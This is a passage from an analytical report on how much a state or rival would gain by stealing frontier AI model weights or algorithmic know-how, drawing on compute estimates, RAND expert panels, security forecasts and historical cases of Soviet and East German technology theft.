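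H100-equivalents probably overstate the thief's ability to run the model, because they measure peak speed, and running a model also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Whoever can buy the newest hardware gets most of that extra growth.

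American export controls are the main reason China can't buy that hardware. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Its tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also have buggy, poorly documented software, and according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, though they can use domestic ones at a higher cost.

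According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a ChinaTechNews commentary, $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 smuggled chips. If each were about as powerful as an H100, they would amount to three Horingers and could run about 6,600 copies.

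Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and in November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of remote access. Renting is awkward for a thief because it means putting the stolen file on somebody else's machines. Nobody outside China seems to know how much compute gets in by these routes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't find out unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

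Washington could also lift the limit by allowing chip exports. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would exceed the computing power of any developer in the table. A Chinese thief's handicap in running the model therefore depends a good deal on US trade policy, and it could shrink much faster than Chinese chip production alone would allow. An American competitor that stole the weights would hardly have this handicap, since the five developers in the table are within a factor of three of one another in computing power.

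### Kaplan's statement

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies almost never release these figures, which measure how badly a raw model predicts text (lower is better). According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

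He also repeated a disclosure by his colleague Sam McCandlish that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

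A run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million by Denain and Wu's formula, under the same assumptions as before. Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could in principle finish it in 58 days. Bad software and slow connections between chips would lengthen the run, perhaps a lot, but a large Chinese company could now complete one run of this size. Anthropic currently spends $225 million on compute and infrastructure in about two days.

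If algorithms have contributed most of the progress, much of the developer's advantage over a thief lies in its methods, which the stolen file doesn't include. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Someone who stole GPT-4o in 2024 would have had a base model about as good as o1's, but not the reinforcement learning that accounted for the difference in scores. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137, so better pretraining didn't make up for the missing reinforcement learning.

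A rival that learns the methods has less need to steal weights, because it could train a comparable model itself for a few hundred million dollars. The first half of Kaplan's statement therefore implies that the weights are worth less whether or not the know-how leaks. The stolen model soon looks dated if the methods stay secret, and if they leak, the weights save the thief one affordable training run and the months it takes.

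If researchers find new algorithms by running experiments on a great many chips, a developer that still has its chips can keep making discoveries at the same pace, while a thief with a tenth as many will make fewer of its own. This can be true even if each model takes little compute to train, because working out how to train it that way may still take vast compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI systems take over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Chips would then be useful both for running the experiments and for running the AI systems that design them.

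Anthropic has reason to favor this account because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But McCandlish conceded that publishing the figure hurt the company competitively, so the account isn't simply advertising.

### The staff

AI developers spend less on staff than on research compute. Epoch AI puts staff at 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and research compute at 45%. For Z.ai in the first half of that year, the shares were 23% and 59%. Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and at most $2.9 billion on staff, since the latter figure also includes all other expenses except inference.

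The leaders nevertheless pay individual researchers far more than their followers do. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Researchers move in both directions, for instance from OpenAI to Mistral, but most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Wang adds that they come for the compute and the colleagues as well as the pay. A developer short of chips therefore finds it harder to hire researchers who could help it make do with fewer.

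Much of what the developer's staff know is never written down in a form another team could follow. They have a sense of which of many plausible experiments is worth the compute, and of when a test result is too good to be true. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of this judgement. Anthropic has thousands of training tasks for it, and Kaplan warns that a carelessly designed reward in even one of them can teach the model bad habits if training is intensive enough. A thief could copy a model that came out well and still not know which tasks the developer had to repair.

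Anthropic behaves as if its know-how were worth protecting. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the stated reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could also give that reason to hide something embarrassing. And staff can take what they know to a competitor, so this part of the lead is less secure than the developer's chips.

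### Models that no customer has seen

The developer's newest models also stay with it, unless the thief happened to take one of them. Kaplan's charts include three Claude models that Anthropic has never released, with their scores on its version of the capability index:

| Model | Month | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Released | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Released | 174.6 |
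| Unnamed | August | Internal | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Released | 177.4 |
| Unnamed | September | Internal | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | – | Best released by 4 December | 179.4 |
| Unnamed | November | Internal | 186.3 |

In September, Anthropic already had a model that scored higher than Fable 5.2, the best model it was selling in December. Its internal models were therefore at least two months ahead of its products by December, and probably about three, compared with the six weeks between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its launch in April. This estimate is rough because the index is Anthropic's own, the charts give only months, and the September model beats Fable 5.2 by just 2.4 points. But Anthropic's November model beats Fable 5.2 by nearly seven points, which is more than the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November,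 with a lower loss on OpenAI's own code than GPT-6.2 Astra (0.732 against 0.761).

How outdated a stolen checkpoint is depends greatly on which file the thief finds. Fable 5.2, taken in early December, would have been about three months behind Anthropic's best model on the day of the theft. After a month of adaptation, the thief would have started four months behind. Moonshot, the strongest open-weight developer, was already at roughly that point. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was about level with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic had passed that level internally in August. Moonshot would therefore have gained almost nothing in general ability. A copy of the November model would have put Moonshot about one month behind and saved it two or three months. These estimates leave out any unreleased models Moonshot has, which would make a theft worth even less to it. In cybersecurity, where followers are further behind,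 either file would be worth more.

A stolen copy may also fall behind faster than it used to. In November, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a three-month-old copy has missed about as much progress as a six-month-old copy would have a year earlier.

The model after that may not have any weights to steal yet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and the security of its weights. Until pretraining begins, that model consists of plans, code and data. The delay also reduces Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic stood still, a rival that kept working would gain six weeks' worth of its own progress, but the loss should be smaller because Anthropic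 can keep improving the models it has already pretrained.

### If a government pays for the rest

A government that can steal a frontier model can presumably also buy chips and hire people, so the developer's remaining advantages would be only a matter of money. China has the money. Anthropic's compute costs about $40 billion a year, and Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI capital spending of $139 billion in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027. Matching the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 would take about 15 sites like Horinger. At an estimated $6.4 billion each, they would cost $94 billion, about two thirds of China's expected spending for 2026.

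Money may not be the tightest limit even for private companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. China's obstacle is chip supply, which a bigger budget can't fix quickly while export controls hold. A stolen checkpoint also goes out of date before new data centres can be built and equipped.

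China's government could move faster by taking chips from Chinese companies and giving them to one project. Epoch AI puts the world's AI compute at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Suppose 12 million of them are in the United States. China would then have 1.7 million by Wang's ratio, about as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The chips would be of different makes, scattered over many sites and already serving customers, so the project would get less out of them than OpenAI gets from its own. It would still have far more chips than any single Chinese developer has now. The ten-fold gap is between companies, and a state willing to shut down much of its AI industry could close a good part of it within months.

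A thief would find staff easier to match than compute. China already has teams that build models a few months behind the frontier with a fraction of the compute, and a government could give them the stolen weights. Giving a thousand researchers an extra $200,000 a year would cost $200 million, half a percent of Anthropic's compute bill. But high pay doesn't produce a leading team immediately. In late 2025 Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them as much compute as anyone in the industry. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. A thief's researchers would have an advantage over Meta's because they wouldn't have to build their own model, at least for the first generation.

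## Expert judgement on whether know-how leaves with the weights and whether theft recurs

The claim that theft transfers only one snapshot assumes that a thief takes the weights alone and takes them once. A state that also had the developer's methods would find the next model easier to build, and a state that could steal the next model wouldn't need to build it. The known leaks are a poor guide to either possibility, since they involved small models and mostly amateur users. Most of the evidence comes from people whose job is to protect secrets.

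### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

For their RAND report of July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how an outsider might obtain a developer's algorithmic insights and what would prevent it. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed in their own time. The experts judged which kinds of theft were feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state spending up to $1 billion, and how well various defences would work. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for real cases.

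The experts worried most about people, especially employees who reveal sensitive information in conversation or at a conference. They also thought even the weakest attackers could exploit some vulnerabilities, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, which RAND's earlier report on weights recommends from the second of its five security levels upward. It can't restrict ideas the same way, because researchers need them to do their jobs, and outsiders can infer some of them from the finished product. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer could get out through an overheard phone call.

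Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much know-how the weights reveal. But one of the precautions they list for the second level is to control the use of algorithmic insights as training data, and Banerjee treats training on such insights as an exception. The more a company trains its models on its own code and research notes, the more likely it is that a thief could learn about its methods from the weights.

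A stronger reason to doubt that weights would be stolen alone is that they are usually harder to steal than insights. In RAND's scheme, a company protects its insights by first protecting its weights to a suitable level and then adding further measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so a thief able to take the weights would find the insights much less well guarded. It would therefore be unusual for a state to steal the weights and get no know-how at all, though taking all of it would be much harder.

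Theft could badly damage a developer's lead because algorithms improve so quickly. Developers have increased their training computing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms make that computing roughly three times as effective each year, for a combined yearly gain of about fifteenfold. A rival that obtains the methods can make up for some of the chips it lacks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the spread of insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. RAND's web summary of the report uses the milder word "erode", which fits the evidence better. The full report also says that some insights give their owner an edge for only a few weeks.

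### What a panel of experts can establish

The RAND panel is good evidence that know-how can leak in many ways and that experts from different backgrounds agree on this. Only three of the 20 experts specialised in spying through human contacts, so the general worry about employees was not confined to specialists in that threat. The experts also largely agreed that a developer should divide up its secrets so that no one employee knows them all.

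Most of the experts with intelligence backgrounds thought specially shielded buildings were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the buildings were worth the money. A different mix of experts might therefore have recommended different measures.

The panel's ratings don't show how much a leak would help a rival. The experts rated attacks and defences, and only one of the 20 had AI research listed as a speciality. The RAND team says it did not try to measure the effect of stealing any particular insight. Its warning about erased leads is therefore a plausible premise of its own, not a finding from the panel.

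Feasibility ratings also cannot be turned into frequencies, because a theft can be easy but rare if nobody with the means has a reason to try it. Security experts get little feedback on their judgements about this kind of theft, because the most successful thefts go undiscovered.

### A forecast from April 2025

Dean (2025) quantified the risk in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. He split RAND's five security levels into one scale for weights and one for secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its frontier model within two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 KB of the most important 10 KB of text and code from the past month.

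His forecast for the leading American company was:

| Date | Weights level | Secrets level | Employees with wide access to secrets | Of these, leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

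Secrets are not better protected than weights at any date. The last column is Dean's guess, based loosely on the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. The sharp improvement in 2027 depends on AI taking over so much research that the company can shut most of its staff out.

Dean's main argument for rating secrets as harder to protect is that they are so small. He writes that a thief needs "around a million times" less bandwidth for secrets than for weights, and gives the amounts as 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month. But those amounts differ by far more than that:

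2 terabytes / 1 kilobyte = 2 × 10^12 bytes / 10^3 bytes = 2 × 10^9

The ratio is two billion, so Dean's text understates it by a factor of 2,000. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, which only requires a very large number. One kilobyte holds about 170 words of English, which is enough to explain a clever idea to somebody who already trains large models, but not enough to convey the thousands of training tasks, the failed experiments or the feel for which result to trust. So a company can fail Dean's test for secrets and still keep most of what its researchers know.

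Parts of Dean's forecast are already out of date. He expected China to stay about six months behind the best internal American models until early 2027. By December 2026, Moonshot's released models were only about four months behind Anthropic's best internal models. A leading Chinese company would therefore gain less from a theft now than he assumed.

He also drew on two polls of people at security workshops. In the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of about 30 attendees answered. In the second, held online in January 2025, ten participants gave probabilities.

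| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 of 27 agreed, 2 disagreed |
| No company will reach level 5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 17 of 27 agreed, 5 disagreed |
| With a budget above $100 billion, the government could get a whole frontier project to level 5 in under six months | 6 of 27 agreed, 15 disagreed |
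| 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person | 51% |
| The same for a Chinese project | 32% |
| The US government would learn of a state's theft of weights in 2027 within a month | 47% |

The first result means that 78% of respondents thought theft before 2030 was more likely than not, or something close to that. It doesn't mean that theft has a 78% probability, and people who go to a workshop on AI security are probably more worried than most. The percentages from the second poll are even less reliable, because in a group of ten, one person who changes an answer from 50% to 100% moves the average by five points.

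The polls are a reason to take theft seriously, since only two of 27 respondents disagreed that a state would steal a frontier model this decade. But nobody asked them whether the thief would also gain the developer's know-how, or how many times it would succeed.

### One chance or many

Banerjee's suggestion that a thief may get only one chance fits Dean's forecast, in which China steals one model in early 2027, the American company raises the protection of its weights by one level, and no second theft of weights follows.

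The thief also has less to gain from a second theft. A rival seven months behind might gain five months from the first copy. If it is then only two or three months behind, stealing a newer copy would gain it only another month or two, while risking exposure of its spies and retaliation. If the second theft takes many months to prepare, the target model may be old by the time the thief gets it.

These arguments are reasonable, but they mostly depend on the developer discovering the theft. Dean's ten respondents gave slightly less than even odds that the US government would notice a theft within a month. They also gave a 33% chance that the government would step in urgently and bring security to level 5 within six months if it learned China had stolen a model able to solve every task in a well-known hacking test. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of quick discovery followed by a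 fast and thorough response. This figure is rough because the two questions describe different thefts, and Dean raised the odds of discovery for a scenario in which the government was already watching closely.

Records of ordinary espionage also suggest that thieves can stay for a long time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median time before anyone noticed an intruder was 14 days overall but 122 days for cyber espionage. One group of espionage intrusions lasted nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so they could no longer find out how those intruders had got in. A victim in that position can tighten security in general without knowing whether it has fixed the weakness the intruders used.

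Anthropic's own charts date five Claude models, two of which it never released, to the four months from June to September 2026. An intruder who stayed for 122 days and could reach the weights would have had several models to choose from. But access to a company's network is far from enough to copy its best-guarded file, and AI developers may watch their weights more closely than Mandiant's clients watch their data. The median also leaves out intruders who were never caught, which biases it downward.

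An employee, like a hacker, can keep stealing for months. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing Google's AI trade secrets for China's benefit, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023. He took documents, which are easier to carry off than a frontier model, so his case is better evidence that know-how leaks repeatedly than that weights do.

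Even a company that meets Dean's standard would not be safe for long against a patient attacker. A 95% chance of stopping a two-month attempt leaves a 5% chance that it succeeds. If the attacker makes six separate attempts in a year, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^6 = 0.26

or about one in four. This assumes that the company only just meets the standard and learns nothing from the failures, so it is a pessimistic figure. It still shows that a developer can be well protected against the next attempt and badly protected over several years.

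The best-known statement of the many-thefts view is the investor Marc Andreessen's remark about nightly downloads, which people tend to remember as stronger than it was. As quoted in *Situational Awareness*, it begins "My own assumption is" and mentions research and code but not weights. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that he made it during an online quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's growing secrecy. Andreessen wrote that OpenAI must be nationalised at once, then explained that he didn't want this and was arguing against closed development. He was making a debating point and claimed no inside knowledge. Taken literally, the remark describes know-how leaking every night, which would speed up a rival's progress without giving it a finished model.

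### What repeated copying does to the lag

Suppose a thief steals the developer's newest model every three months, needs one month to get each copy working and can't improve any of them. When the thief starts using the first copy, it is one month behind the developer. The thief steals the second copy at the end of month three but can't use it until the end of month four, when the first copy is four months old. Switching to the second copy cuts the lag back to one month. As long as the thefts continue, the lag moves between one month and four and averages two and a half.

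If the thief copies a checkpoint every *T* months and takes *d* months to adapt each copy, its lag varies between *d* and *d* + *T* months, unless its own research gives it a smaller lag. The next table applies this to a rival that would be seven months behind without theft, again with *d* set to one month.

| How often the thief copies | Range of the lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | About 1 month | 1 month |
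| Every month | 1–2 months | 1.5 months |
| Every 3 months | 1–4 months | 2.5 months |
| Every 6 months | 1–7 months | 4 months |
| Once a year | 1–7 months | 5.5 months |

A single stolen checkpoint loses its value because the developer keeps improving its models. A thief who steals the latest checkpoint every quarter keeps pace with the developer without doing any research, so the main argument that theft transfers only one snapshot no longer applies.

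But even nightly theft leaves a gap, because the thief has to adapt each copy before using it, and the model is that much older by the time it runs. Adaptation should get faster with practice. The second copy will probably have much the same architecture as the first, so most of the thief's software will already work, and adaptation might take a week instead of a month. In the three-month example, the lag would then range from one week to a little over three months. Copying still never puts the thief ahead, and it provides no extra chips to run the model on.

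Repeated theft is also worth much less to a rival that is already close. A company that would be four months behind without stealing gains only a month and a half on average from copying every three months. It may prefer to spend the effort on its own research, especially since access can end without warning. If the developer finds the intruder, the last stolen copy will gradually become outdated, and a thief that had neglected its own research would fall further behind than it was before the first theft.

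### If the know-how leaks and the weights don't

Early in 2023 an intruder stole details of how OpenAI designed its systems from an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, and the public heard about it more than a year later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the details helped a competitor.

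Such a leak helps a rival only by raising its pace. In the earlier calculation, a rival that stole only the weights cut its lag from seven months to two, and at half the developer's pace it was back at seven by month 11. If the same rival had been keeping up with the developer and stole only know-how, which made it a quarter faster, its lag would shrink by a quarter of a month every month:

| Months after the theft | Lag with stolen weights only | Lag with stolen know-how only |
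|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.75 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 7 | 4 |

The weights are worth more than the know-how for about seven months, after which the know-how is worth more. These figures are invented, and the know-how column assumes that secrets keep leaking, because a single batch of methods would go out of date. A rival that stole both would start two months behind and, if it kept the faster pace, catch up in month nine. Theft of both is the most dangerous case for the developer, and RAND's work gives some reason to expect it from a capable state.

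In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. He thought stealing the secrets would help China at least as much as a tenfold larger computing cluster, and that failing to protect them was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He assumed that better algorithms would produce a tenfold gain about every two years. MIRI's newer estimate is seven to ten months, so the same tenfold advantage would now represent a much shorter lead, and stolen methods would become outdated sooner.

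He also predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and we can't tell from the public record whether he was right. Chinese companies did produce strong reasoning models soon after OpenAI. That speed is consistent with a leak, but good researchers would also achieve it by reading the published work and training on American models' answers.

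Unlike Brundage, Aschenbrenner believes that companies can keep these secrets. He says that only a few dozen people at a lab really need the details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms such as Jane Street protect ideas that could be passed on in an hour's conversation. He accepts that security might slow research by a tenth and thinks a country should gladly accept that delay. Security helps the developer's lead only if it slows the rival by more than it slows the developer. If both lose a tenth of their speed, their relative pace stays the same. Security should therefore help a company whose rival depends heavily on leaks, but if the rival makes its own discoveries, the company would be slowing itself down for little benefit.

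If rivals obtained a developer's methods but not its weights, the developer would still have the best model and more chips than a rival such as Moonshot. But it could no longer count on superior knowledge to improve faster. Its remaining advantage in speed would come from running more experiments and learning the results first.

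## Studies of earlier technology theft

Economists and historians have traced what some states gained by stealing technology before AI models existed. Nobody outside government has yet watched a rival work with a stolen frontier model for several years, but the older cases show how much theft advanced the countries that stole, and whether those that copied a machine later built a better one.

### Twenty years of spying on West Germany

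East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the information its informants in the West sent home. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate what the spying was worth to the East German economy between 1970 and 1989. They analysed 151,627 pieces of information and 16 industrial sectors, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

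Each item had keywords attached, and Glitz and Meyersson sorted the 2,000 most common ones by sector. An item with the keywords "piezoceramics" and "titanium", for instance, counted towards both ceramics and chemicals. Almost a fifth of the items had no keyword that pointed to any of the 16 sectors, so they dropped out. For each sector, the study then looked at how the productivity gap between the two countries changed over three years. In simplified form:

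change in gap = *b* × (stolen items / output) + other factors

The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity minus the logarithm of East German productivity, where productivity means output for a given amount of labour and capital. The other factors include the initial gap, the difference in patenting, and anything peculiar to one sector or one year. If *b* is negative, the sectors that received more stolen information did better at catching up.

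Glitz and Meyersson found that two decades of East German espionage narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany, though a large gap remained. They estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. Equivalently, the American Economic Association reports that spying kept productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been (1 / 0.867 = 1.153), which was worth roughly €10 billion a year. For example, if East German productivity was 30% of the West German level (an invented figure), it would have been 26% without the spying.

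The estimate is uncertain. Spies may have collected most on products that East German factories already planned to make, in which case output would have grown anyway. To allow for this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis in two ways, one relying on long-standing informants and the other on informants' departures. Over three-year periods, both gave a larger effect on output per worker, but with a larger margin of error. The result also depends a good deal on computers and electronics. When they left that sector out, the simplest estimate for output per worker fell by about a third, and its standard error was nearly as large as the estimate.

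The spies stole nearly twice as much information, relative to output, for computers and electronics as for any other sector. Even so, productivity in that sector grew by about 8% every three years in West Germany and about 5% in East Germany, so the East German industry fell further behind. If the study is right, the gap would have widened faster without the espionage.

East Germany also stole persistently, and half of its 20 most productive informants reported for at least 15 years. It still stayed far behind, because its engineers had to turn each document into a product and its factories then had to make that product. By contrast, a thief that keeps copying finished AI models can stay close behind their developer.

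Theft may have weakened East Germany's own research. In a *Science* article about an earlier version of the study, quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson says that espionage seemed to "eat up" investment in research and development. More spying coincided with fewer patent applications. He called espionage a way to keep up, but "not a strategy to become a world leader." The historian Kristie Macrakis told *Science* that easy access to secrets had discouraged both the state and industry from investing in research, and that East Germany's attempt to make advanced memory chips ended in a fiasco.

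### Three Soviet copies

The Soviet Union copied three famous American machines, with different results:

| American original | Soviet copy | Delay | What the Soviet Union built next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb, tested July 1945 | Tested August 1949 | 4 years | Hydrogen bombs of its own design, 1953 and 1955 |
| B-29 bomber, first flight September 1942 | Tu-4, first flight May 1947 | Under 5 years | Jet and turboprop bombers of its own design, 1952 |
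| IBM System/360, announced April 1964 | Unified System, early 1970s | 7–8 years | A copy of IBM's next system, late 1970s |

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The Soviet designers were under pressure to finish quickly, so they copied it. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the atomic spies together saved about two years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a company blog post, says historians credit them with saving one or two. On those figures, the Soviet Union would have been five or six years behind the United States instead of four, so the theft shortened the delay by between a fifth and a third.

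The Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium that the design required. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would get enough uranium, and technical problems later shut the first production reactor for a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, many of them in mines. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany saved a year on their first experimental reactor.

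Stolen information helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept, and the Soviet leadership set two groups of physicists to work. One group received the stolen material. The other did not, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, came up with a different design, the "layer cake", which the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that work on the American concept continued until early 1954 and never led to a usable weapon. The Americans had already found that the concept was wrong. Soviet physicists then worked out how to build a much more powerful bomb and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test of that kind.

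The Soviet Union went on to innovate after copying the atomic bomb. Holloway attributes this to the strong community of physicists it had built before the war, who could use the intelligence and would have developed a bomb without it, though more slowly. A rival that steals an AI developer's research notes may inherit some of the developer's mistakes, particularly if the notes are a few months old and the developer has since changed its mind.

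In 1944 three American B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union kept them, and Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft, which became the Tu-4. Tupolev's engineers had a complete, working B-29 but no factory that could build one. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so the engineers had to work to match even the thickness of the skin.

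The Tu-4 was a successful Soviet copy of Boeing's B-29, but it was already out of date. Boeing flew a jet bomber, the B-47, seven months after the Tu-4's first flight. However, the Soviet aircraft industry had learned new materials and production methods by making the Tu-4, and it did not keep copying Boeing. Tupolev's turboprop Tu-95, which is still in service, first flew in November 1952, seven months after the American B-52.

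IBM's System/360 was a family of computers that could all run the same programs. At the end of 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to base its own computers on it, largely to use the software already written for IBM's machines. East Germany and other allies joined the effort. By the time their first models were in production, IBM had brought out the System/370, so the Soviet bloc copied that as well and stayed years behind. Soviet engineers had designed good computers of their own, such as the BESM-6, but much of the money and staff now went into following IBM.

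Three cases are a risky basis for a general rule, but the Soviet Union used its copies of the bomb and the bomber to get started while its best designers worked on what came next, whereas its computer programme consisted of copying. The computer industry also moved quickly, which made each copy obsolete sooner, and in that respect it is the closest of the three to AI.

### Why a stolen design may not be enough

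Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article in *International Security*, that copying has become much harder since those days. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A country therefore needs laboratories, specialised machine tools and experienced workers before it can use the plans to copy one. It also needs know-how that the original makers learned by trial and error and never wrote down, and that is spread among thousands of people.

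Their example of easy copying is the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete when it entered service in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships and limited access to British technology, yet it matched the new type within three to five years. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets.

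China had a far better start when it set out to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of another stealth aircraft, bought foreign engines to study, and spent about $22 billion developing its own engine between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about 20 years after the project began, with underpowered engines and features that made it easier to detect. The J-20 was only somewhat cheaper, at $100–120 million against $143 million for an F-22. Those prices imply a saving of 16–30%, though the article itself gives 14–20%.

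Even the original maker of a technology can lose the ability to produce it. From the 1990s the United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to make the material again.

In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may lack details, be out of date, or include instructions that outsiders can't follow. The most common objection he had heard was that a state with enough political will can find a way. He answered that some skills take years to acquire, no matter how much a country wants them.

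Others objected to how the Gillis measured success. The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that stealth had spread remarkably little, given that the physics behind it dates from the 19th century. Horowitz and Pasandideh's *Correspondence* (2019) also responded to the article in *International Security*. Michael Horowitz had a stake in the argument because the Gillis had quoted him as an example of the view they rejected, that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy.

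Comparing only two cases is also a weakness. Germany in 1906 and China in 2005 differed in many ways besides the complexity of what they were copying, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. The article's verdict on the J-20 is outdated, because China has since built the aircraft in large numbers with Chinese engines. That looks more like a long delay than a permanent barrier. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) notes that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is part of the supply chains and university research that produce new technology.

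### A model needs no factory

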